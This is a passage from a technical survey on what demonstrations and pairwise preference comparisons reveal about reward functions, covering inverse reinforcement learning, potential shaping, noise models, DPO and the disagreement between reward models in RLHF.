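An epsilon-greedy agent chooses an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the best one. With ε = 0.2, it moves when at home and stays when at work, each with probability 0.9. It would do the same if the reward for staying at work were 2, or if it had the pay-as-seen reward, because its error rate does not depend on how much reward it loses by an error. Its random actions take it to states that an optimal agent would avoid, so the observer learns the best action in every reachable state. But the class of rewards consistent with its behavior is as large as for an optimal agent whose whole policy is known.

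Under the true reward, a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 would move from home with probability 0.71 and stay at work with probability 0.87. Under the pay-as-seen reward, both probabilities would be 0.73. The observer can tell the two rewards apart because the model assumes a precise link between how much reward a mistake loses and how often the agent makes it. Skalse and colleagues similarly note that, in noisy comparisons, Boltzmann noise reveals the sizes of differences in reward, while many other kinds of noise do not. If people's mistakes come from habit, or from not noticing an option, their frequency may have little to do with how much reward they lose, but the formulas would still convert that frequency into rewards.

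The information also becomes harder to collect as the agent gets better. With β = 10, the Boltzmann-rational agent leaves work about once in 180 million visits. An observer could in theory calculate exactly how bad leaving is from that frequency, but in practice would almost certainly see only optimal behavior.

### Reward scale and temperature

The derivation assumed that the observer knows λ. Without it, the observer can't determine the scale of the reward. Multiplying r and λ by the same positive number also multiplies Q_soft and V_soft by that number, so the policy, which depends only on their ratios to λ, doesn't change. An agent with a reward of 1 for staying at work and λ = 1 behaves like one with a reward of 100 and λ = 100. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling β. A careful agent with little at stake can therefore behave the same way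 as a careless one with a lot at stake. Cao and colleagues take λ as given and Kang sets it to 1, and in both cases that choice sets the units of the inferred reward.

The loss is harmless for some uses, because positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution all preserve the ranking of policies. An observer who knows that the agent is an MCE agent, but not how noisy it is, can still learn how the true reward ranks every policy in that environment. In the two-state world, three of the four numbers are free and the fourth determines the ranking. If shaping sets both rewards for staying to zero, that fourth number is the ratio between the two rewards for moving, 9 to −10, and log π gives the same ratio. Optimal demonstrations narrow the ratio only to a range. For instance, if moving from home has a reward of 9, any reward below −8.1 for moving from work fits the behavior.

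The scale does matter when combining rewards. If an observer adds up the inferred rewards of two people, the person whose noise the observer has overestimated gets more weight. Even the ranking depends on the noise level being the same in every state. If β could differ freely between home and work, the observer could learn from each of the two probabilities only which action was better, as with an optimal agent.

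### Tasks with a deadline

A known deadline can remove most of the ambiguity if the reward function stays the same throughout. On the last step there is no future to consider, so an MCE agent's choice depends only on the immediate rewards, and what the observer learns about them also applies to the earlier steps. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward function can change from step to step, the observer can choose a separate value for each state at each earlier time, which leaves as much ambiguity as before.

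Suppose the MCE agent starts at home and has two steps, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9.

- If it is at home for the last step, it chooses "stay" and "move" with equal probability, so the two actions have the same reward there.
- If it is at work for the last step, it stays with probability 0.73. The log-odds are 1, so staying at work gives 1 more than leaving.
- On the first step, it moves from home with probability 0.64. Since the two actions give the same reward, the agent must prefer being at work for the last step. The size of this preference shows that leaving work gives the same reward as either action at home.

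The observer now knows all four rewards up to one shared constant. In the endless version, two numbers remained free.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) defines a reward as weakly identifiable if behavior reveals the differences in return between all trajectories with the same starting state, and as strongly identifiable if behavior reveals every r(s,a) up to a shared constant. With deterministic dynamics and one starting state, weak identifiability always holds for the maximum-entropy agents the paper studies. In this setting, an agent follows each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its return, so the log of the ratio of two trajectories' probabilities equals the difference in their returns.

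Recovering individual rewards from returns means solving a system of linear equations, one per trajectory, and the trajectories must vary enough to make this possible. Cao and colleagues show that there must be some step at which the agent could be in any of the states. Suppose every action in the two-state world took the agent to the other state. It would alternate between home and work whatever it did, so adding c to the rewards at home and subtracting c/γ from those at work would not change its behavior. In the ordinary two-state world the agent can also stay where it is, so two steps are enough.

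With random dynamics, even weak identifiability can fail. Kim and colleagues describe a world in which every action leads to a completely random state, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. The agent cannot steer toward that state, so it chooses all actions with equal probability, as it would if every state had the same reward. The example also refutes what they call a common misconception, that the probability of a trajectory under the best maximum-entropy policy is always proportional to the exponential of its return, multiplied by the probabilities of its transitions. In deterministic worlds this formula is exactly right for an agent that looks ahead, so Cao and colleagues go too far when they criticize it for tacitly assuming that the demonstrator is myopic. They also extend the positive result to random dynamics, provided that different sequences of actions produce sufficiently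 different patterns of expected visits.

These conclusions depend on what the observer assumes about the reward for the state in which the agent finishes. Cao and colleagues allow such a reward, but the observer has to know it. If the agent in the example got a bonus for finishing at work, unknown to the observer, it would move from home on the last step more often than it stayed. The observer would wrongly conclude that moving itself was rewarding.

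### Continuous worlds and limited data

The theorems so far assume a finite number of states and actions, but driving a car involves positions and steering angles that vary continuously. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result for MCE agents to continuous states and actions, in tasks with a fixed number of steps and rewards that may change over time. Demonstrations still determine the reward up to potential shaping, except that the reward can also change on any set of states and actions that the agent has zero probability of visiting. When actions vary continuously, any single combination of state and action has zero probability, so demonstrations can never determine the reward of one exact steering angle.

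They also study how fast an observer can learn the reward, assuming that it is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from the curb. When the weights are fitted to n demonstrated trajectories, both the squared error in the weights and the avoidable mismatch between the predicted and actual distributions of trajectories shrink in proportion to 1/n. Earlier error bounds for IRL shrank only in proportion to 1/√n, so making the bound ten times smaller took a hundred times as many demonstrations instead of ten times. They prove that no method can learn the weights at a faster rate than 1/n when the dynamics are deterministic and the model is correct. With random dynamics, it is still unknown whether any practical algorithm is as efficient as the data allow.

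The guarantee for the weights holds only if no change in the weights amounts to potential shaping. A feature that equals 1 on every step would violate this condition because, whatever the feature's weight, it adds the same total to every trajectory. The rates therefore describe how quickly an observer can find the right equivalence class, and more demonstrations do not help the observer choose a reward within that class.

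### Demonstrators whose preferences change over time

All these agents discount exponentially, giving a reward t steps away the weight γᵗ. Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate hyperbolic discounting with an agent deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards gives 30. Going home gives 0 and ends the episode. With k = 1, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so the agent prefers this plan to going home. Once the agent is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it prefers to go home.

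Exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such reversals. With any other kind, "optimal" has several possible meanings. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan and exercises. A naïve agent buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees this and doesn't buy the membership. Skalse and Abate define a noisy version of each, modeled on the Boltzmann-rational policy.

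For the naïve and sophisticated versions, they proved that behavior identifies the reward up to a modified potential shaping, in which the agent's own Q-function falls by Φ(s) for every action in state s. That again leaves one free number per state. But the modified shaping has no simple formula, so one has to compute the new rewards backward from the end of the episode. It also preserves only the choices of an agent that discounts in the same way.

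In the gym example, a noisy naïve agent with β = 1 buys a membership with probability 0.73 and, once at the gym, exercises with probability 0.27. It would behave the same way if the reward were instead 1 for buying the membership, −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefits, because it would still value buying at 1 and exercising at −1. But an agent that discounted exponentially with γ = 0.9 would exercise under the original reward, where the full plan is worth 8.9, and would buy the membership and go home under the second. So no amount of observing a naïve agent can show whether the person would be better off exercising or simply likes having a membership.

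Skalse and Abate proved that this problem affects nearly all tasks that end within a fixed number of steps. Unless the agent's weight on the next step equals γ, every reward has a counterpart that produces the same behavior but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with γ. They exclude only environments where the agent's choices never affect which state comes next, apart from ending the episode. If the agent's weight on the next step equals γ but its later weights differ from exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate show only that some environments have the problem.

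The theorem also applies to agents that are consistent over time. For example, the behavior of an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.5 does not determine which policy is optimal at 0.9. The difficulty comes from using the reward with different discounting from that which produced the behavior, as an observer must do to help a hyperbolic discounter follow a consistent plan.

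## What comparisons between trajectories reveal

Demonstrations show only what an agent chose to do. In a comparison, a person judges two trajectories that may contain any actions, including ones that no sensible agent would take. Skalse and colleagues worked out what remains unknown about the reward function after unlimited comparisons if the person judges trajectories by their returns.

### Exact returns

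The most generous assumption is that a person can state the exact return of every trajectory. If the trajectories begin in the agent's possible starting states, their returns determine the reward up to potential shaping with zero potential in every starting state. Rewards for transitions the agent can never reach also remain undetermined, here and in most of the results below.

Shaping lowers a return by Φ(s₀), so it leaves every return unchanged if the potential is zero at every starting state. To see that no other change to the reward does this, suppose two rewards give every trajectory the same return, and pick a path from a starting state to some state s. The two rewards may assign different totals to this path, but the rest of the trajectory must cancel the difference exactly, whatever the agent does next. The difference between the two returns from s onward is therefore the same for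 every continuation, and it serves as the potential of s.

If the agent in the two-state world always starts at home, Φ(work) can take any value without changing the returns. For example, the shaped reward from earlier, which gives 9 for going to work and −10 for leaving it, gives each trajectory from home the same return as the true reward. If the agent sometimes starts at work, the returns determine all four rewards.

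### Noisy comparisons

Now suppose the person only compares trajectories, with errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model. If P is the probability of preferring the second trajectory, then

G₂ − G₁ = (1/β) log(P / (1 − P))

By comparing every trajectory with a single reference, the observer learns how much each return differs from the reference's, but not the reference's own return. So the potential no longer has to be zero in the starting states, but it must be the same in all of them. If the agent always starts at home, two numbers remain free in the two-state world, as many as after watching an MCE agent. If it can start in either state, only a constant added to all four rewards remains free, because the person can also compare a trajectory from home with one from work. Watching an agent doesn't provide this comparison, because the agent never chooses between starting states.

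These trajectories are infinitely long, so real people compare fragments. If the fragments can have any length, noisy comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is 0, so the formula above gives the reward of the step. With β = 1, the person chooses a step of staying at work over the empty fragment with probability 0.73, and chooses each of the other three steps over it with probability 0.5. The rewards are therefore 1, 0, 0 and 0.

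The result depends on comparing fragments of different lengths. If both fragments always have the same length, adding a constant to every reward changes both returns equally, so the comparisons can't reveal the constant. This matters in tasks like the maze, where episodes can differ in length. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) found that return-based learning performed catastrophically in such grid worlds until they added a stopgap for this problem.

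Comparisons of single steps also give no information about the discount factor. Suppose the reward is −2 for moving from home and still 1 for staying at work. With γ = 0.9, going to work is worth −2 + 9 = 7, but with γ = 0.5 it is worth −2 + 1 = −1, so the agent should stay at home. The single-step comparisons are the same in both cases. Skalse and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the observer knows γ.

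### Why errors help

As with demonstrations, the observer can use errors to infer how large a difference in reward is, so a person who never makes any reveals less. If the reward for staying at work rises from 1 to 2, this person's answers stay the same, while a noisy person's probability of preferring a step at work to nothing rises from 0.73 to 0.88. But the observer needs to see each pair many times to estimate the error rate, and a person who repeats the same mistake every time would mislead it.

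For noiseless comparisons of fragments, how much stays open depends on the environment. The scale is always unknown. At the other extreme, the rewards can undergo any change that keeps their order and leaves zero at zero, such as cubing them. Skalse and colleagues give an example of each:

- One state has two actions with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives the same return as taking the second once. Only rewards in the same ratio preserve this tie, so nothing but the scale is free.
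- A state with a single action leads to a second state, where all rewards are 0. As long as the reward for the first step is positive, its size makes no difference to the ranking.

For whole trajectories, they prove only that the scale and the shaping described above remain undetermined, and they leave the exact class as an open problem. In the two-state world, a tie happens to provide the remaining information needed to rank policies. Going to work, coming straight back and then staying home has a return of 0, the same as never leaving. Once shaping has set both rewards for staying to zero, this tie means the rewards for moving must be in the ratio 9 to −10, which determines the ranking of all policies.

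### The assumed noise curve

The extra information in noisy comparisons comes from an assumption about how errors relate to returns. Suppose people choose a good outcome over a middling one two times in three, the middling one over a bad one four times in five, and the good one over the bad one eight times in nine. The logistic curve fits these frequencies. So does a version of the Bradley-Terry model with linear scores, in which the chance of choosing an option is its reward divided by the sum of the two rewards (discussed in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025).

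| Outcome | Reward, logistic curve | Reward, linear scores |
|---|---|---|
| bad | 0 | 1 |
| middling | 1.39 | 4 |
| good | 2.08 | 8 |
| equal chance of good and bad | 1.04 on average | 4.5 on average |

A guaranteed middling outcome is better than the gamble under the logistic curve but worse under linear scores. More comparisons of these outcomes would never favor one model over the other, because exponentiating the logistic rewards always produces linear scores with the same choice probabilities.

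Zhao and colleagues conclude that the observer must know beforehand how errors relate to preference strength, and they consider the usual assumptions mostly unverifiable. Even a small change in the assumed curve relating the two can matter when preferences are strong. *Preferential Normalizing Flows* (2024) describes the probit model, which uses a normal distribution in place of the logistic one. A preference that people express 99.99 percent of the time is 9.2 times as strong as one they express 73 percent of the time under the logistic curve, but only about 6 times as strong under the probit curve.

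Rewards are even harder to identify when the noise can vary between pairs. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who pay more attention to some comparisons than others and who may lean toward one option by default. If the observer places no restrictions on attention and defaults, every candidate reward fits the choices. For example, a reward of −1 would also fit the preference for staying at work over nothing if it were combined with a default strong enough to outweigh it.

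Some richer noise models become identifiable with a different kind of question. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each option its own noise variance, so comparisons alone no longer determine the rewards up to a constant. Also asking whether each option exceeds two fixed standards solves this problem, because the two probabilities give two equations for the option's two unknowns, its average reward and its variance. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) studies errors that are correlated across options. Its model can be identified from choices of the best of three options, but not from choices between two. Both methods still assume normally distributed noise.

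### Judging decisions instead of returns

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a fragment by how far its actions fall short of optimal ones, measured by the sum of their advantages A⋆, rather than by its return. In the two-state world, moving from home and staying there both have a reward of 0, but a person might prefer moving because it takes the agent to work. Staying has an advantage of −0.9 and moving has 0, so under this model with β = 1 the person would prefer moving with probability 0.71. In a delivery game they gave to online workers, the model predicted people's comparisons better than the return-based model did.

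Such comparisons identify the optimal policies even without errors, because the highest-ranked fragments are exactly those in which every action is optimal. With logistic errors, they also reveal the advantages, so they are exactly as informative as the policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent.

An observer who wrongly assumes that people judge by returns would then mistake the advantages for rewards, an error that *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines. In the two-state world, the inferred rewards would be −0.9, 0, 0 and −1.9, which are the true rewards after shaping with V⋆, so the error does not change the optimal policy there. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) suggests this as a reason why return-based learning still worked on comparisons from people trained to judge by advantages.

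### Rankings and random outcomes

If people do judge by returns and make no errors, random outcomes can still leave the observer unable to find the best policy. Knox and colleagues give an example with a safe action that always gives a reward of 0 and a risky one that wins or loses with equal probability. Losing gives −10. If winning gives 11, the risky action averages 0.5 and is the better choice, but if winning gives 9, the risky action averages −0.5 and is the worse one. In both cases, a person who compares outcomes ranks winning first, the safe outcome second and losing last.

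The observer could instead ask the person to choose between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over trajectories. Asking whether the person would take the gamble or the safe outcome distinguishes the two cases. The observer can also vary the odds of a gamble between the best and worst trajectories until the person finds it as good as a third trajectory. Those odds determine where the third return lies between the other two. This is the standard way to measure utility in economics, going back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Skalse and colleagues use it to prove that preferences between lotteries determine the reward up to positive scaling and shaping with equal potential in all starting states. The method works even if the person never makes errors, but the person has to weigh probabilities correctly.

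Ranking impossible trajectories would also help identify the reward. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider a person who ranks every conceivable infinite sequence of states and actions without error, including sequences the environment doesn't allow. If γ is at least 0.5, the ranking determines all returns up to a positive scale and a shift. For rewards of the form r(s,a), only the scale and a constant added to every reward remain undetermined.

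Their proof uses the timing of rewards the way a lottery uses probability. Suppose γ = 0.9, and the person judges a middling step repeated forever to be exactly as good as seven of the best steps followed by the worst step forever. The first seven steps carry 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 percent, of the total weight, so the middling reward lies about 52 percent of the way from the worst to the best. When γ is at least 0.5, some arrangement of best and worst steps matches any percentage. When γ is smaller, the first step outweighs all the later ones together, so no arrangement matches certain percentages.

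Skalse and Abate leave open whether their condition on γ is necessary, but some lower limit on γ is. With γ = 0.1 and possible rewards of 0, x and 1, the first step at which two sequences differ decides their order whether x is 0.5 or 0.6, so both values give the same ranking and cannot be told apart from it.

In the gambling example, an impossible sequence in which the agent wins and then loses would have a return of 11 − 9 = 2 in one case and 9 − 9 = 0 in the other, so it would beat the safe outcome only in the first case. Comparisons like this can also partly solve the problem of the noise curve. If the more common answer always favors the higher return, majority answers about enough sequences determine the returns up to scale and shift, and the error rates then determine the curve. But people would have to give sensible answers about sequences that could never happen. When they rank only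 possible trajectories, the guarantee can fail completely. In a tree-shaped environment where no state repeats until the rewards end, the returns can change in any way that preserves their order without affecting the rankings.

### Comparisons and demonstrations together

The table orders these sources roughly from most to least informative, ignoring transitions that never come up. It assumes that people judge by returns and that the observer knows β.

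| Data | What else stays free | Free numbers, start at home | Free numbers, start in either state | Ranks all policies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | nothing | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | shaping, zero potential at the start | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | shaping, equal potential at the start | 2 | 1 | yes |
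| Preferences between lotteries | the same, and scale | 3 | 2 | yes |
| Noisy demonstrations | all shaping, S'-redistribution | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | depends on the environment | 3 | 2 | here, but not always |
| Optimal demonstrations | optimality-preserving changes | 4, within limits | 4, within limits | no |

Every source in the table is enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment, except noiseless comparisons, which can fail when outcomes are random.

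Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever neither source could be computed from the other. Noisy demonstrations and preferences between lotteries are such a pair. Preferences between lotteries distinguish a lucky outcome from an unlucky one but leave the scale unknown, while demonstrations with a known β determine the scale but show only the average reward of each action. In the gambling example, the ranking of the outcomes and an optimal agent's choice are another such pair, because the ranking does not show whether the gamble is worth taking and the choice does not show which outcome is better. With unlimited data, noisy comparisons of whole trajectories contain everything that noisy demonstrations reveal about the states the agent can reach, so adding the demonstrations would not help. Most sources are ambiguous in similar ways within one environment,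 and Skalse and colleagues expect combining data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity more.

With limited data, the order of the table can reverse. Suppose β = 1 in the gambling example. A noisy person prefers the safe outcome to winning about once in 8,100 comparisons if winning has a reward of 9, and once in 60,000 if it has a reward of 11. In a thousand comparisons the observer would probably see no errors in either case, and so could not tell whether to gamble. A Boltzmann-rational agent with the same β takes the gamble 38 percent of the time in the first case and 62 percent in the second. About fifty demonstrations by this agent would usually distinguish the two cases, and one choice by an optimal agent would be enough to do so.

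Researchers combined demonstrations with comparisons well before this theory existed, for example in Atari games. Skalse and colleagues left to future work the question of how much information a data set of a given size contains. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) studies a simpler problem without sequences of decisions. A learner receives n samples from an unknown distribution, each with an error-free label of good or bad, and forms comparisons by pairing every good sample with every bad one. The estimation error then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, whereas the error of an ordinary average shrinks as 1/√n. The samples resemble demonstrations and the labels resemble feedback, but the faster rate relies on error-free labels, which human judges rarely provide.

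## What preference data leave open in language model rewards

Developers train language models partly on people's choices between two answers to a prompt. They use these choices to train a reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single score, and then train the language model to write high-scoring answers. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

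The results on trajectories apply here in a simple form, with the prompt x as the starting state and the whole answer y as a single action that ends the episode. But people normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the data don't link one starting state to another.

### A free number for every prompt

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing answer y₁ over y₂ depends only on the difference r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂). Adding a number C(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x therefore leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Each prompt can have its own C(x), so even unlimited comparisons leave one constant per prompt undetermined.

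Imagine a language model that advises someone living in the two-state world. It receives the prompt "I'm at home" or "I'm at work" and answers "stay" or "move". Let the true reward for an answer be Q⋆, the value of following the advice once and then behaving optimally. With β = 1, people would then choose at the same rates as the Boltzmann-rational agent, preferring "move" at home 71 percent of the time and "stay" at work 87 percent of the time. Any reward with the same two gaps, 0.9 and 1.9, fits these choices equally well, including all four in this table:

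| Prompt | Answer | True reward | Reward model A | Reward model B | DPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| home | stay | 8.1 | 0 | 2 | −0.55 |
| home | move | 9 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.35 |
| work | stay | 10 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| work | move | 8.1 | 0 | −1 | −1.35 |

### Why the offset cancels in training

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. They showed that equivalent rewards also lead to the same trained language model under the usual RLHF objective, which is to maximize the expected value of r(x,y) minus a penalty:

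λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the language model before this training, and the KL divergence measures how far the new distribution of answers, π, has moved away from it. The penalty keeps the language model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. If π_ref gave every answer the same probability, the penalty would have the same effect as the MCE agent's bonus for randomness. The solution has a similar form too:

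π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all answers. An offset C(x) multiplies every numerator by exp(C(x)/λ), and multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so it cancels. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = λ log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + λ log Z(x)

Two rewards with the same optimal π can therefore differ only in the last term, which depends on the prompt alone. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, comparisons also leave only a function of the prompt undetermined, and this does not affect the optimal π.

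Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this cancellation to train language models. Substituting the last formula into the Bradley-Terry model removes Z(x) and leaves only the probabilities of the two language models. Developers can then fit the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained model's implied reward is λ log(π/π_ref), the one member of the equivalence class for which Z(x) = 1 at every prompt.

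The table's last column shows this reward for λ = 1 and a reference model that gives each answer a probability of one half. The reward's level depends on the reference model. If the reference model answered "move" at home 90 percent of the time, the DPO rewards at home would be −0.84 and 0.06, even with the same preferences.

### Where the offset matters

Picking the highest-scoring of several answers to one prompt is also safe, since the offset raises all of them equally. Filtering answers by a score threshold is unsafe. Suppose a developer shows users only answers that score above 1. With reward model A, only the advice to stay at work passes. With reward model B, both answers at home pass, including the bad one, and neither answer at work does.

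The two reward models also disagree about whether "stay" at work is a better answer than "move" at home. If a developer sorted answers to different prompts by score, for example to find the prompts that the language model handles worst, the order would partly reflect arbitrary offsets.

Adding reward models together with fixed weights doesn't change which answer wins when their offsets change, because the offsets add up to another number that depends only on the prompt. With more cautious ways of combining models, the offsets can change the winner. For example, a third reward model might score "stay" at home 0.5 and "move" 0. If a developer gives each answer the lower of its scores from this model and model A, both answers get 0. If the third model's offset at home were 5 higher, model A's scores would be the lower ones for both answers, and "move" would win. With an offset 5 lower, the third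 model's scores would be used instead, and "stay" would win.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, encountered this problem when combining reward models by taking medians and minimums. They added a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each compared pair, which pulls the scores for each prompt toward an average of zero. This puts the reward models on a common level, but it doesn't determine whether one prompt's answers are better than another's. Labels on single answers, such as whether a summary is factually accurate, fix the level.

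The offset can also affect training. Rafailov and colleagues note that without a suitable baseline for each prompt, updates may vary so much that learning becomes unstable, even though the optimal policy is the same.

### Which answers the comparisons connect

When people compare only answers to the same prompt, the data leave at least one free number per prompt. Whether they leave more depends on which answers people have compared. The comparisons form a graph, with a dot for each answer and a line between any two answers that people have compared. If the lines connect all n answers, directly or through other answers, the data determine all n − 1 independent differences in reward. If the dots fall into separate groups, each group has its own unknown offset. For example, if people have compared only A with B and C with D, more votes on those pairs won't show whether A is better than C. *Recent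 advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a connected graph as necessary for a global ranking. Comparing an answer to one prompt with an answer to another would fix the two prompts' offsets relative to each other.

The comparison graph in real data is far from connected. In the dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues used, each of 170,000 conversations ends in a single pair of answers, so the graph consists largely of isolated lines. Any score for a third answer has to come from what the reward model has learned about similar texts.

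Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend connectivity to this situation. They start with a family of reward functions, such as all weighted sums of certain features, and look for two members that nearly agree on the compared pairs but differ widely on the answers of interest. Connectivity is the smallest possible ratio of their disagreement on the compared pairs to their disagreement on the answers of interest. If the ratio is zero for two rewards, no amount of such data can distinguish them. For example, if both answers in every pair had the same length, any weight on length would fit the data equally well.

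They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets and tested them on general-purpose instructions. The two data sets that emphasize safety had the lowest connectivity to the test, and models trained on them ranked 74 to 75 percent of the test pairs correctly. The model trained on the best-connected data set reached 78 percent. A model trained on data from the same source as the test reached 82 percent despite lower connectivity, because the differences in reward were larger. Another reward model supplied the correct rankings, so these figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

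### Equally accurate reward models that disagree

Preference data would not determine a prompt offset even if people had compared every possible answer to every prompt. A reward can also be unknown because nobody has compared answers of a certain kind, but more data would fill that gap. Such gaps matter more in RLHF, because training pushes the language model toward whatever scores highest, including answers unlike those in the data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore argues that accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee good results after optimization.

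Eisenstein and colleagues tested this in 2023. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each with five different seeds to make 25 reward models. The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For the largest size, with 3 billion parameters, accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8.

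The researchers then used each reward model to pick the highest-scoring of 16 answers. The picks of two reward models with different pretraining seeds differed more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue and at all three sizes tested. Offsets can't explain this, because they never change which answer to a prompt scores highest. Full RLHF training increased the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

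Averaging several reward models, or penalizing answers on which they disagreed, made the results more robust. Neither method helped with errors that all the reward models shared. For instance, language models trained for summary quality still became too wordy, and those trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also reports that ten identically configured reward models gave inconsistent scores to the same answer. This is weaker evidence, because scores for a single answer can differ simply because the models have different offsets.

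Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied what shapes rewards where preference data leave them open. They trained reward models from two base models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, with the same comparisons and settings. They scored every entry in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement relatively higher, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships relatively higher. In an earlier pair, trained by another developer on identical preference data, the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest.

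The difference shrank early in training and then leveled off. More data made it smaller, and about 100,000 comparisons largely removed it between Llama and Gemma. This suggests that the difference came from a lack of relevant data rather than exact non-identifiability. But reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. One-word answers are also an unusual test, since few people ask for them. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a milder effect on ordinary answers. Whatever their training data, reward models scored text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did.

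Testing reward models on a standard set of prompts may not show which one to use. In experiments with small language models, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that a reward model's accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test was negatively correlated with the quality of the language model trained with it. Accuracy on the prompts used in training predicted quality better, particularly when the measure accounted for how harmful each error was.

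### When no reward fits the comparisons

In every case so far, some reward has explained the preferences. Pukdee and colleagues show that such a reward is guaranteed to exist if the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from two sources. The Bradley-Terry model then holds, and an answer's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. The condition can fail when, for example, someone writes the preferred answer by editing the rejected one.

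If no reward fits the true preferences, training still produces one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this reward implies the Bradley-Terry preferences closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence with each pair weighted by how often it appears. In their simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted preference rates were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the Bradley-Terry model was false and 2.8 points when it was true.

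The weighting of comparisons can determine which answer ranks first. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. People prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, A to C 60 percent and B to C 88 percent. The majority preference is correct for every pair, but no scores match all three figures, because the first and last imply that people would prefer A to C 92 percent of the time. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first, and collecting more data in the same proportions would not correct the error. If the data contained three times as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, the scores would be 1.14, 0.96 and 0, and A would rank first.

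In this example, people make mistakes at different rates because some differences are easier to notice. Perhaps B and C are short, while A is long and few people read it to the end. The paper models the log-odds of a choice as

η + βΔ

where Δ is the true difference in reward, β measures attention to that comparison and η is a default lean toward one option. A split near 50–50 can mean that two answers are about equally good, or that they differ in a way that most people miss. (An evaluator who cannot see the relevant facts at all has β = 0.)

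Even without default leans, if attention can vary freely between pairs, any rewards that put each pair in the right order fit the data. A, B and C could just as well have rewards of 100, 1 and 0. If attention were the same for every pair, it would only change the scale of the rewards. How well the rewards can be identified therefore depends on how freely attention can vary, which the choices do not show.

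A test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models, found a small departure from the Bradley-Terry model. If each language model had a single score, the log-odds would sum to zero around any loop of comparisons. The part that violated this rule made up 4.2 percent of the total variation, compared with an average of 2.5 percent from sampling noise alone. The test rejects a single score per language model at the one percent level, but the best such scores lose only about 0.0034 bits of information per vote. Uneven attention could cause this pattern, as could pooling votes from different people and prompts.

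### Measuring how strong a preference is

Response times can help distinguish choices between nearly equal options from choices where a person missed a difference. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* also analyzes an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but almost none about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

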